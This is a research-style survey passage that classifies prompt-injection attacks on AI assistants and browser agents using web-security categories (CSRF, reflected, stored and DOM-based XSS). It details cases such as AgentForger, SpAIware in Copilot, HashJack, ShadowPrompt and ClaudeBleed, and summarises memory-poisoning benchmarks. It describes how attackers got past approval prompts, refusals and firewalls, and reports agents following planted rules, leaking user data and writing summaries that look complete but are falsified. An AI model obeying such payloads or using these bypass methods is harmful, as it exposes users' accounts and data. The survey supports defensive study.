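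Some researchers compare prompt links with a different web attack, cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker makes a signed-in user's browser send a request that the user did not intend. For example, a customer who is logged in to the kitchen shop might open a page on another site that makes the browser send the shop an order for 40 kettles. The browser attaches the customer's login cookie as usual. As Rapid7's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF, XSRF)* explains, the shop cannot distinguish this request from a real one. No script runs in the shop's pages. Microsoft calls CSRF a "one-click attack", which also describes Reprompt.

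Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, classifies as CSRF a link that runs a prompt in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Corona notes that requiring a secret key does not help if the victim has already entered it, just as a password does not protect a customer who is already logged in. By default, the program still requires the user's approval before each use of a tool, which limits what the forged prompt can do.

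In 2026 the security firm Zenity described an attack it named AgentForger. ChatGPT's Workspace Agents feature let users build an agent by describing it, and the page for building agents ran any prompt included in its URL. The victim had to be signed in, have access to the feature and have connected at least one service, such as Outlook. One click on a link then created an agent that could use the connected services, turned off the approval step for Outlook and set the agent to check the victim's mail every five minutes for instructions from the attacker. Zenity compares this to CSRF, except that the attacker forges an entire agent instead of a single request. By the first test it is a stored attack, because the new agent keeps the attacker's instructions and acts on them in later runs.

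The strongest reason to accept the comparison is where the attacker's text enters the context. When a user clicks a crafted Comet link, the assistant treats the click as if the user had typed the instruction, as the independent researcher Olejnik observes. Security technologist Schneier (2025), in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, cites this attack, CometJacking, as an example of models' inability to separate trusted commands from untrusted data. Models do have that weakness, but the attack does not depend on it. Even a model that could perfectly separate the user's words from everyone else's would obey, because the software presents the attacker's words as the user's. As in CSRF, the fault is the software's assumption about who wrote the request.

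OpenAI's response to Tenable's report fits this reading. The company began checking the Sec-Fetch-Site header before running a prompt from a link. Browsers add this header to show whether a request came from the same site or another one, and websites commonly use it to defend against CSRF. OpenAI can make this check without judging whether the prompt is malicious.

Once the prompt is running, though, the attack resembles XSS more than CSRF, because the agent gives the attacker much the same powers as a script in the victim's page. PortSwigger's *XSS vs CSRF* calls CSRF "one-way" because the attacker can cause a request but cannot read the response. The attacker who orders 40 kettles, for example, never sees the customer's order history. XSS is "two-way" because a script can read the site's responses and send them elsewhere. Reprompt, SearchLeak and CometJacking all sent data back to the attacker,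 and Reprompt could use each answer to choose the next question.

The two readings are therefore compatible, and reflected XSS already combines them. PortSwigger points out that a reflected script usually arrives through a request from another site, so a defence against forged requests can stop it. The usual defence is a token, an unpredictable value that the site puts in its own links and forms. A shop that required a valid token with every search would reject the attacker's link, even if its results page failed to encode the query. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to run prompts from other sites can block a malicious link even if its model would have followed the instruction.

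PortSwigger adds that tokens do not protect against stored XSS, because the visitor who opens the infected page makes a genuine request. Similarly, checking the origin of every link would not stop the mail assistant from acting on a false note about invoices that it saved the week before, because the customer's request for help with an invoice is also genuine.

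## How does a stored attack on an agent work?

The mail assistant's false note about invoices could do harm only if the assistant read the attacker's email, saved the claim, loaded the note a week later and then acted on it. The attacker took part only in the first step, and any of the later steps could have failed. Researchers have since measured how often agents complete each step, and one researcher demonstrated the whole sequence on a widely used Microsoft product.

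### A false memory in Copilot

In 2025 Microsoft gave Microsoft 365 Copilot a long-term memory, switched on by default, for saving facts about a user for use in later conversations. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a write-up of a conference talk by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a harmless demonstration in which a document made Copilot save invented details about the user to that memory, including a preference for Mandarin. Copilot then answered English questions in Mandarin in later conversations.

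Rehberger also built a version that steals passwords. The user uploads a biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction hidden in the middle and asks for a summary. Copilot writes a normal summary and asks whether it was helpful. Whether the user answers yes or no, Copilot then saves a memory that the user likes passwords and codes to appear in a small web page beside the chat, in a font from a particular server. The instruction takes effect only after the reply because, in Rehberger's experience, delayed instructions often get past safeguards.

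In a new conversation, the user mentions a password. Copilot follows the supposed preference and writes the page with the password in the font's address. When the browser requests the font, it sends the password to the attacker's server. Microsoft's code removed ordinary image tags from such pages but still let them load fonts from outside servers.

The second conversation doesn't use the biography, which the user could have deleted by then. Only the saved memory connects the two conversations, so the attack is stored. According to Embrace The Red, it affects all of that user's future conversations until somebody removes the memory. The only sign the user gets is a line in small type under their message, saying that Copilot has updated its memory. Rehberger calls this combination of a planted memory and a continuing leak SpAIware. Microsoft reported the route into memory fixed in December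 2025 and the leak through fonts fixed in March 2026.

A demonstration has to work only once, so it gives little idea of how often the attack would succeed. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the attack many times and record where it fails.

### Four stages and three rates

Xie and colleagues took stored XSS as their model and divided a stored attack on an agent into four stages:

- **Injection.** The attacker's text reaches the agent, for instance in a message, a web page or a tool that the user installs.
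- **Persistence.** The agent or its software saves the text, or a version of it, in persistent state.
- **Incorporation.** In a later session, the code that assembles the context includes what was saved.
- **Activation.** The model does what the attacker wanted.

In the formula for assembling a context, persistence puts the attack into P, the whole persistent state, and incorporation brings it into p, the part the model reads.

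Xie and colleagues call incorporation "direct loading" when the software reads saved material into every session, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does with AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions. They call it "conditional loading" when the agent has to search for the material or open a file.

Three rates measure an attack's progress through the stages:

write rate = attacks saved ÷ attacks attempted

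incorporation rate = saved attacks read again ÷ attacks saved

activation rate = attacks that achieve their aim ÷ saved attacks read again

The second and third rates count only the attacks that survived the previous step, so multiplying all three gives the share of attempts that succeed:

end-to-end success = write rate × incorporation rate × activation rate

The agent that saves the most malicious text is therefore not necessarily the easiest to attack. In an earlier version of the study, which tested three models, MiniMax-M2.7 saved 86.4% of the attacks and GLM-5.1 saved 64.2%. But GLM-5.1 was more likely to read a saved attack again and to act on it, so its end-to-end success rate was slightly higher, at 42.0% (0.642 × 0.760 × 0.861) compared with 40.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

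### What Xie and colleagues measured

The latest version of the benchmark has 486 cases in three domains (online shopping, travel booking and investment portfolios), and the researchers ran it on five models. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent receives a message from the attacker designed to make it save something. The researchers then discard the conversation but keep the agent's memory and files. In the second session, they send an ordinary, harmless request and record the agent's answer and tool use. Because this session starts with an empty context, the attacker can influence it only through the saved memory and files.

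On average, the agents saved 77.4% of the attacks, reread 86.3% of the saved ones and acted on 64.6% of those they reread. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the three averages gives about 43%, but averaging rates across models before multiplying them generally gives a slightly different result from multiplying each model's rates first and then averaging.

The incorporation rate depended heavily on where the agent saved the attack. Material the software loads by default always came back in the second session, while material the agent had to retrieve came back about half the time. Two of the benchmark's three kinds of storage load by default, which raises the average. An assistant that kept everything in a searchable archive would probably have a lower rate, even with the same model.

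Results also varied with the attacker's aim. Attacks that planted a false fact, such as an incorrect company policy, succeeded in 73.6% of cases. Attempts to change the agent's actions, such as making it do something the user had not asked for, succeeded in 35.5%, and attempts to change its preferences in only 6.8%. In the preference cases, the user's second request set explicit requirements, such as a budget, and the attacker wanted the agent to choose something that broke them. The agents mostly kept to the requirements. False facts succeed more often because agents normally take facts from their context, and the user's request may contain nothing to contradict them.

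The figure for preferences could be much higher when the user leaves the choice open. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted a rule in a file of behaviour rules for Codex and for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The rule was to recommend one brand of credit card. The user then asked how to manage everyday spending better. Each model had ten trials. Codex recommended the card in all ten with GPT-5.5 and in four with GPT-5.2. Claude Code recommended it in one with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in none with Claude Opus 4.7.

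The benchmark's main weakness is that, in the first session, the attacker's message reaches the agent as a query, where a user's request would normally be. Agents are meant to remember much of what their users tell them, so an agent that saves 77.4% of these messages might save far fewer if the same text came from a stranger's email or web page.

### What the attacker has to control

Other studies differ in how much access they give the attacker. In AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, the attacker inserts malicious records directly into the agent's memory or the documents it searches, according to *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Testing this attack can show what an agent does with a malicious record, but not whether the agent would have saved one itself.

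In MINJA, an attack published in 2025, the attacker only sends the agent queries, as any user would, and gets it to save the harmful records itself. The attacker doesn't need to break into the memory but does need to be able to use the agent. Other people are at risk only if the agent also uses those records when it works for them.

Gadgil and colleagues start later, with the payload already in one of the user's files. They suggest it could get there through an earlier prompt injection, an ordinary security flaw, or a user copying someone else's configuration from the internet, which is plausible because programmers often share such files. They also tried to use outside text to make the agents overwrite their own files, but this did not easily work. They tested this only in an initial exploration and give no success rate, so the result is weak evidence that agents protect these files.

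*Zombie Agents* (2026) is about keeping a payload in an agent's memory. Gadgil and colleagues describe its method as self-reinforcing injection, tested on memory that an agent searches and on sliding-window memory. A sliding window keeps only the most recent material, so an attacker who wants lasting control has to get the payload renewed before newer material displaces it.

### Planting a memory through a document

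*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the mail assistant's situation. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code, and uses it to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user. The attacker cannot see or edit the memory and takes no part in any conversation.

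The researchers looked for a payload they could reuse with different documents and false memories. One language model proposed a version, and they tried it on a batch of examples. A second model examined the failures and suggested why the assistant had not saved the memory, and the first model revised the payload. After several rounds, the researchers kept the version that worked best on assistants they had not used in the search.

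With the payload optimised by this search, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories about the user's tastes and opinions. It saved only 4.2% when a simpler attack put the false memory in an invented user review at the end of the document. A low write rate against a simple payload is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe.

The researchers tested the later stages separately. They put false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations, half of them on subjects related to the false memory and half on unrelated subjects. Some of the memories concerned how the assistant should talk to the user, and others concerned actions, such as where to send files. The results for two of the six models were:

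| | GPT-5.5, conversation | GPT-5.5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, conversation | Claude Sonnet 4.6, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved from the document | 99.8% | 91.5% | 64.2% | 6.5% |
| Read again, related subject | 92% | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| Read again, unrelated subject | 6% | 13% | 6% | 14% |
| Followed once read, related subject | 54% | 79% | 69% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly at the first stage, when it chose what to save. It saved few false memories about actions, but it followed 60% of those already in its memory when the subject was related.

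These figures are for assistants that write their own memories, but in some products a separate program watches the conversation and decides what to keep. This setup lowered GPT-5.5's write rate to 75.0% for conversation and 46.5% for actions. Much of the risk therefore depends on the software around the model, as it did with default loading in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues.

Pulipaka and colleagues estimate end-to-end success at 41.0–73.9% for conversation and 3.0–66.0% for actions across all six models and related subjects. Text from a stranger can therefore succeed at least as often as the messages in the benchmark by Xie and colleagues, which arrived in the user's place. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Pulipaka and colleagues had optimised their payload and these estimates leave out unrelated subjects, where success was at most 1% for conversation and 5% for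 actions.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the assistants' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They had chosen these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows the attacks worked outside the laboratory but does not give a success rate for new ones. Developers have released several newer models since the study appeared in May 2026, and these may respond differently.

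MemHarmBench adds evidence about agents that do longer tasks, including an example similar to the invoice attack. An imported note tells the agent to name a different company as the recipient of an expense payment, and the agent saves this as a rule. The note then disappears. In a new session, the user asks for a summary of the expense, and the agent writes one that looks complete but names the attacker's company.

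Wang and colleagues ran 288 cases of this kind, three times each, on two agents with two models each. Once an agent had saved a rule from outside material, it followed the rule in 59–76% of cases, depending on the agent and model. The range was 75–90% for rules that came as direct instructions, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differed. On average, in 55.7% of the cases with a saved rule from outside material, the agent followed the attacker's rule and also finished the user's task without any visible irregularity.

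The study provides less evidence about the first stage, because the user's first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which many real users would never do. If the agent saved nothing, the researchers asked it once more.

In a separate test without the second attempt, the researchers showed Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, a shopping page with a seller's picture. The picture contained an instruction to remember to rank that seller's product first, although it had the lowest score. The agent saved the rule in 52.5% of cases, and in 40.0% it later put the product first, compared with 2.5% when the picture was clean. This is far above the 6.8% that Xie and colleagues found for preferences, even though the product's score gave the agent a reason to refuse. The tasks and models were different, so it is hard to say which change mattered most, but 6.8% is not a general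 limit.

### Repeated sessions

The earlier estimate of a saved note's chances over 50 readings assumed that the readings were independent. Gadgil and colleagues tested that assumption by giving agents two similar tasks with an unrelated session between them. They found that the first task could change the result of the second in either direction.

In one test, a planted rule required every new program the agent wrote to include code that reads and displays the user's private login key. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the rule in 60% of first tasks and 100% of second tasks. By the second task, the project already contained the first program and its malicious code, which the researchers think the agent took as a precedent. In another test, a rule required the agent to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. Haiku's rate fell from 80% on first tasks to 10% on second tasks,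 but the user's computer still had the flawed package, which is why the agent saw no need to install it again.

An agent can also refuse a payload without removing it. Claude Opus 4.7 never added the code that displays the login key, but it left the rule in the file every time. If a user later switched to a weaker model, that model might follow the rule.

Unrelated work does not necessarily remove a stored payload either. Wang and colleagues planted a rule in Claude Code, then ran up to four ordinary, unrelated sessions before the test. The share of all cases in which the agent followed the rule fell by only five percentage points with each of two models. Four sessions is a short time for an assistant that someone uses every day, so the experiment cannot show whether a payload would last for months.

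### How well the web's stored class fits

As in stored XSS, the payload takes effect after a delay, and the attacker doesn't need to be present when it does. Gadgil and colleagues also compare these attacks to stored XSS. They compare other indirect prompt injection to reflected XSS, but that comparison fits less well, because a reflected XSS payload arrives in the user's request and a payload that an agent finds in a web page does not.

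The kitchen shop saves every review it accepts, so a script in a review is almost certain to reach the database unless the shop filters it out. But an agent that writes its own memories can leave a claim out, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually did with memories about actions. This gives the defender an extra chance to stop the attack, except where saving is automatic, as in an inbox that keeps every email.

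An agent can help the attacker by rewording what it saves. In Gadgil and colleagues' test with the outdated package, the payload was in a reference file that Codex might not open. GPT-5.2 did not install the package, but it rewrote the instruction and saved it in AGENTS.md, which Codex reads at the start of every session. This moved the payload from conditional to direct loading without any further action by the attacker.

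A saved payload may never be retrieved. A stored script runs for anyone who opens the right page, whatever they came to do there, but a memory that an agent has to look up usually returns only when the user raises a related subject. An attacker can prepare for this, because many systems choose memories by comparing their meaning with that of the user's request. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model reword false memories to resemble questions that the user was likely to ask.

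False facts resemble stored XSS less closely than changed actions do, because a script makes the browser do something, whereas a false fact only misinforms the agent. On the web, a review that lies about a kettle but contains no script is not XSS. For agents, such a lie can still be part of a prompt injection, because the attacker's first message may instruct the agent to save it. In the later session, however, the agent reads a false statement rather than obeying a command. The 35.5% success rate for actions is therefore a better counterpart to stored XSS than the 73.6% rate for facts.

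The biggest difference is often the number of victims. Unlike a review on the kettle page, the false memory in Copilot affected only the user who had uploaded the biography. The attacker could reach a second user only if that person also gave Copilot the document. This is closer to the attacks Steffens and colleagues studied, in which the payload is stored in one visitor's browser and runs again on each visit. A stored attack on an agent is more like the shop's reviews when several people's agents read from the same memory or files.

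## Is there a DOM-based attack on an agent?

In the earlier mail assistant example, a side panel copied an instruction from after the "#" in a supplier's web address. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) reports a very similar attack on the assistants in three real browsers. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells network security.

### HashJack

The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker takes the address of a genuine page, such as a bank's, adds a "#" and an instruction, and sends the link to the victim.
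2. The victim clicks the link. The browser requests the page without the part after the "#", and the bank returns its usual page.
3. The victim asks the browser's assistant a question about the page.
4. The assistant's code puts the question and the full address, including the instruction, into the context.
5. The model follows the instruction as it answers.

HashJack does nothing until the victim asks the assistant something, whereas Reprompt needed only a click. But a HashJack attacker can use almost any website. If the link goes to a bank's website, a victim who checks it finds the bank's real domain, and the assistant's false answer appears next to the bank's real page.

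Simonovich tried the attack for six purposes. Five required only a misleading answer, such as a fake support number, a false login link or a wrong medicine dose. The sixth was to make the assistant send the user's data to the attacker.

| Product | Misleading answers | Links to the attacker's site | Sent data by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | Yes | Yes, but a click opened a confirmation box | No |
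| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Often turned into a Google search | No |
| Claude for Chrome | No | No | No |
| Atlas, OpenAI's browser | No | No | No |

In the data test, a user of a demonstration bank site looked at some transactions and asked about a loan. Comet then sent details about the user to the attacker's server by including them in a URL it fetched, the same method as in Reprompt. Comet could do this because it was an agent. Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome only answered questions at the time, so the victim had to click the link or call the number. These results date from the summer of 2025, and Google has since designed an agent for Chrome that can click and type.

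Simonovich does not say how many times he tried each prompt, so the table gives no success rates. It is also unclear why the attack failed on Claude for Chrome and Atlas. The assistant's code may not have passed the end of the address to the model, which would block the attack every time, or the model may have received the instruction and ignored it, which it might not always do.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published three months before HashJack, describes tests of attacks through web addresses, tab titles and hidden form fields. New defences reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a set of four types of browser attack. Anthropic gives no separate figure for addresses and doesn't say whether its code still passed them to the model. Cohen's *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025), published a month before HashJack,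 lists the end of the address as a possible hiding place. Simonovich's main contribution was to show that the attack worked on products people were using.

HashJack is client-side and DOM-based, like the attack through the mail assistant's side panel. It is also reflected, because the instruction arrives with the question that triggers it and nothing remains after the session. It therefore belongs in the same cell of OWASP's table as the kitchen shop's gift page.

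### The server that receives the payload

As with the gift page, the website's logs and network filters won't show HashJack's payload, because according to Simonovich it never leaves the browser.

This is true of the traffic to the bank but not of the attack as a whole. HashJack works only if the instruction reaches the model, which normally runs on the assistant provider's servers. Simonovich describes browsers sending the full address to their assistants, so Perplexity, Microsoft or Google can see the payload even though the bank can't. The payload could stay off every server, as it can in DOM-based XSS, only if the model ran on the user's device.

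Providers can use this access to look for attacks. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context for instructions, including those in hidden text and altered images. The bank's name makes the link convincing, but the bank can't scan the payload because it has no copy, and it may never learn that an attacker used its page.

### ShadowPrompt

HashJack contains no script, so it is DOM-based only by analogy, but ShadowPrompt began with a real DOM-based XSS flaw. Koi Security, which sells tools for managing browser extensions, found the attack in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and The Hacker News (2026) reported it in March. The extension, a program that users add to the browser, puts Claude in a side panel, where it can read pages, click and type.

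Anthropic had built the extension to receive prompts from web pages for an introductory demonstration, and it accepted them from any subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA (a test that checks whether a visitor is human) made by Arkose Labs. Koi found that an old version of the CAPTCHA was still online and had two mistakes in its code. It accepted messages from any website, and it inserted text from those messages into its own page as HTML.

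An attacker could combine these weaknesses with a web page that loaded the old CAPTCHA in an invisible frame and sent it a message containing a script. The CAPTCHA's code inserted the script into its own page, where it ran with the authority of the claude.ai subdomain. The script then sent a prompt to the extension, which passed it to Claude as if it were the user's own request. The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. In Koi's demonstration, the attack stole a token that gave lasting access to the user's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

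The flaw in the CAPTCHA was DOM-based because the script passed from one page to another inside the browser. Arkose's server sent only its usual files and never received the script. The second part of the attack was a client-side prompt injection, but it had little in common with HashJack because Claude's extension received the instruction through a channel meant for trusted senders, not while reading an address or a page. As in CometJacking, the attack therefore did not depend on the model confusing instructions with data.

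A different kind of XSS on a claude.ai subdomain would have worked just as well for the attacker. *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes a similar attack on Comet, whose extension trusted every subdomain of perplexity.ai. (UXSS, or universal XSS, gives an attacker access to many sites at once.) The researchers, whose company sells tools for finding such flaws, put their script after a "?" in the address of a logout page. Browsers send this part of an address to the server, and a firewall in front of the site blocked the script until the researchers found a version it missed. The CAPTCHA attack didn't have to get past a firewall, but both attacks gave the attacker control of the agent's extension.

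The Comet attack could also bypass the model. The script sent commands directly to the extension to open the user's Gmail and return the contents of the page. Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* warns that the same design exposes other browsers to this kind of control. When a script calls the tools directly, no payload enters the model's context, so the attack is not a prompt injection, even though it uses the agent's powers.

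### ClaudeBleed

Anthropic responded to ShadowPrompt by accepting prompts only from claude.ai itself, not from its subdomains. LayerX then found an attack, known as ClaudeBleed, in which another extension in the same browser could still send prompts.

Chrome lets extensions run code inside web pages. LayerX built an extension with no special permissions that ran its code inside the claude.ai page and sent prompts from there to the Claude extension. The Claude extension checked that a message came from claude.ai but not whose code had sent it.

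LayerX's extension had to get around two safeguards. Claude asked the user to confirm sensitive actions, so the extension kept sending approval messages until Claude went ahead. Claude also refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders, so the extension changed the label on a "Share" button to "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it. In LayerX's demonstrations, the extension shared a private file, sent an email and copied private program code. An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension onto the victim's computer.

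ClaudeBleed is client-side, but it is a poor fit for the DOM-based class. The attack needed no XSS flaw in the claude.ai page, and the prompt came from a program the user had installed, not from a web address or any other data about the page.

The relabelled button is closer to what "DOM-based" means on the web. OWASP describes DOM-based XSS as a change to the browser's model of a page that makes the page's own code behave unexpectedly, while the server's response stays the same. LayerX used a similar method against Claude. The server sent a button marked "Share", but Claude read a different label in the browser. However, the new label was a false description rather than an instruction, so on its own it would not be a prompt injection.

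Researchers have since found related attacks in other products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes BragJack, a demonstration in which one malicious extension took over AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) reports that the extension redirected the browser's traffic to give each assistant a complete set of instructions. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) covers a later attack in which an extension could approve prompts and run programs through Claude's desktop application.

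### Hidden text in a page

In the most common attack on a browser agent, the attacker puts an instruction in a web page, often where a person won't notice it. This doesn't require a special link or a malicious extension. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave, which hid instructions in white text on a white background and in comments in a page's HTML. When a user asked the browser agent Comet to summarise the page, the hidden text could make it fetch a one-time password from the user's email.

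This attack is client-side if code on the user's device collects the page's text. Varonis saw an extension in Comet convert the open page to a simple text format and send it to Perplexity. If a chatbot's own server fetched the same page with the same hidden text, the attack would not be client-side. Whether the attack is client-side depends on the assistant as well as the attacker's text.

An attack that uses hidden text is usually not DOM-based, because the website's server sent the text. The name is misleading here because a side panel reads all of a page's text from the DOM, but the classification depends on how the text got there. Varonis made Comet visit another site by putting an instruction in a page's title, a weakness Perplexity has since fixed. The title came from the server, so the attack was client-side but not DOM-based. It would have been DOM-based if code in the page had copied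 the same title from the end of the address. An assistant that reads only the finished page cannot tell the two cases apart.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions to AI systems and found 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They searched for known phrases, so they would have missed instructions with unusual wording. They could also only find text that servers send, so they would have missed an instruction at the end of a link in somebody's email.

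Few of these instructions resembled Brave's demonstration. Website operators wrote 81% of them, and users posted only 2%, in places like forums and blog comments. Instructions from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. Many aimed to disrupt AI systems that collect web pages, or to stop them reusing the content. Only 13 tried to extract secrets or an assistant's standing instructions. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. A side panel that copies only the page's text would not pick these up.

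### What a defender can do with the distinction

Whether an attack is DOM-based matters a lot to the website's owner. A shop can delete an instruction hidden in a product review because the review is in its database, but it has nothing to delete in a HashJack attack, where the instruction is at the end of the page's address. The shop could add page code that removes unexpected text from the end of the address, but that code would have to run before the assistant read the address.

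The provider receives the payload in all four attacks when it runs the model on its own servers, but the payload arrives in different forms:

| Attack | Genuine site's server | Assistant's provider |
|---|---|---|
| HashJack | Does not receive the payload | Receives it as part of a web address |
| ShadowPrompt | Does not receive the payload | Receives it as the user's request |
| ClaudeBleed | Does not receive the payload | Receives it as the user's request |
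| Hidden page text | Sends the payload with the page | Receives it as part of the page |

A provider that scans only untrusted content could miss the prompts in ShadowPrompt and ClaudeBleed, because its own extension has labelled them as the user's words. Both attacks are client-side, like the other two, so classifying an attack as client-side does not show whether its prompt is labelled this way.

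For the assistant's developer, most defences are the same whether the text came from the address or from the server. OWASP likewise advises web developers to use the same protections against all client XSS, wherever the data came from. Google plans to have a separate model that sees no untrusted content check what Chrome's agent is about to do. Such a check does not depend on where an instruction was hidden. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes tests that Perplexity commissioned before releasing the Comet browser. The auditors used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from Gmail, and attributed the weaknesses to Comet's failure to treat outside content as untrusted.

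How the assistant's code presents a page to the model can also affect whether the model follows instructions in the page. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained instructions. Models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, but in only 0.2–1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Preserving that structure can help a developer defend against hidden page text, but an instruction in a web address has no page structure to preserve.

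The address allows a simpler defence. An assistant can usually answer a question about a page without the part of the address after the "#", so its code can remove that part before the model receives anything. This blocks HashJack's route every time, however persuasive the instruction is. The developer cannot remove the page's text in the same way, because the user asked about it. A minor drawback is that some sites use the end of the address to record which part of the page is open, and the assistant would lose that information.

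Even this rule would not stop every DOM-based attack. Suppose the kitchen shop fixes the XSS flaw in its gift page by having the page code insert the name after the "#" only as plain text. A script in the link no longer runs. But if the link contains an instruction in ordinary words, the page still displays it, and a side panel that ignores the address will read it from the page.

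## Which attacks fit several classes or none, and do other classifications place them better?

Some attacks have features of more than one class. For instance, an attacker can use a link to write to an assistant's memory, or plant text on a website that an agent reads but never saves. How to class such attacks depends on whether their influence survives the session and whether code on the user's device inserts the text into the context, the two tests introduced earlier. Researchers have also proposed other classifications that group the same attacks differently.

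### Links that write to memory

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button. It is a prompt link, like the one in Reprompt, that opens the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page. In February 2026 Microsoft, which sells security products, reported that some companies had added a second request to these links, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complied, it summarised the page and also saved a memory that could influence later answers.

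Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Companies could install ready-made software for this, which its makers advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures show how many companies tried the technique, not how many memories they planted. Microsoft demonstrated a successful memory write with a fictional website, but says that results varied between assistants and over time. In several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

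The links arrive in the same way as in Reprompt, but a successful one is a stored attack because the saved memory affects later sessions. If the assistant summarises the page and saves nothing, the same link has no lasting effect, so the class depends on the assistant as well as the link. Similarly, in AgentForger, one click created an agent that went on working for the attacker. Calling either attack "stored" is correct but omits that it arrives through a link.

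A planted memory could also help an attacker who didn't plant it. Many of the websites have comment sections, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust the site might give extra weight to a stranger's comment there.

In August 2026 Varonis published three flaws in Copilot Personal under the name CoSnitch. One involved the undocumented parameter mentioned earlier, which made a link's prompt run by itself. The researchers learned of it from Copilot, which described it while explaining why such a link would not work. Another let the prompt search the user's connected accounts and send out what it found. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

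The remaining flaw worked without the link. The researchers hid instructions in a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the attacker's text in its memory and returned a normal-looking summary. In one example, the saved text made Copilot say that a known security flaw posed no risk.

CoSnitch therefore covers two attacks of different classes. The link that steals data is a reflected attack, because it leaves nothing in Copilot's memory, and the summarised page is a stored one. Varonis says a prompt in the link could also write to memory, which would make the link much like a "Summarize with AI" link, but its work on the link focused on stealing data.

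### A memory written without the model

In October 2025 LayerX, which sells browser security, described an attack on ChatGPT called Tainted Memories. A user who is logged in to ChatGPT follows a link to a malicious page. The attack is a cross-site request forgery (CSRF) because the page makes the user's browser send a forged request, which adds a memory to the user's account.

The next time the user asks ChatGPT for something, the memory can enter the context. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for a program, and ChatGPT included code that would fetch more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT also gave a warning, but LayerX considered it easy to miss. LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack, so the demonstration is hard to check.

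Tainted Memories is a stored attack, but the model does not decide what to save. How often the write succeeds depends on whether the server checks where the request came from, so a cautious model can help only later, when it reads the memory. In the experiments on stored attacks, by contrast, some models protected users mainly by refusing to save a false memory.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian put forged memory requests in a class of their own. They argue that these requests are ordinary CSRF with an unusual target and not prompt injections in themselves, because the write can happen without the model reading anything malicious. The saved text need not be an instruction. In an example they constructed but did not test, it is a false statement that the attacker's wallet is an institution's verified payment address.

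They are right about the step that saves the text. But if that text contains an instruction and the model follows it in a later session, the second step is prompt injection. Both names are useful because they identify different failures: the server accepted a request that the user never made, and the agent later trusted what that request had saved.

### Text on someone else's server

A malicious kettle review is stored in the web's sense because it is in the shop's database. In *Prismata*, Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of attack "cross-site prompting" and present it as the agent's version of XSS. In their example, a product review contains instructions for a visitor's agent to reply with the visitor's credit card details.

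The shop keeps the payload, but if the visitor's agent saves nothing, the attack is session-bound but not reflected, like the email that the customer deleted after reading it once. It is not DOM-based either, because the text came from the shop's server, so none of the web's three classes fits.

Now suppose the shop has its own assistant, which reads reviews from the database to answer customers' questions. For this assistant, the same review in the same place is a stored attack, because the database is part of the assistant's persistent state. The planted review in TicketOracle worked this way.

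*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by the software auditing firm Trail of Bits, describes a case between these two. The firm sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user. When the user asked a browser agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or parts of other messages. Trail of Bits compares this to persistent XSS, also called stored XSS, because the website shows one user's text to another.

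However, the message is in the user's own account, like the malicious email in the mail assistant's inbox. The attack is therefore stored only if a later session reads the message and follows its instructions again.

The firm also uses "reflected" more broadly, for an agent that read a planted document and then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The effect was immediate, as in reflected XSS, but the payload was in the document rather than in the user's request.

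Attacks through tool descriptions are another borderline case. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool comes with a description of what it does. The agent's software puts this description into the context to guide when the model uses the tool. An attacker who controls a tool can put an instruction in its description.

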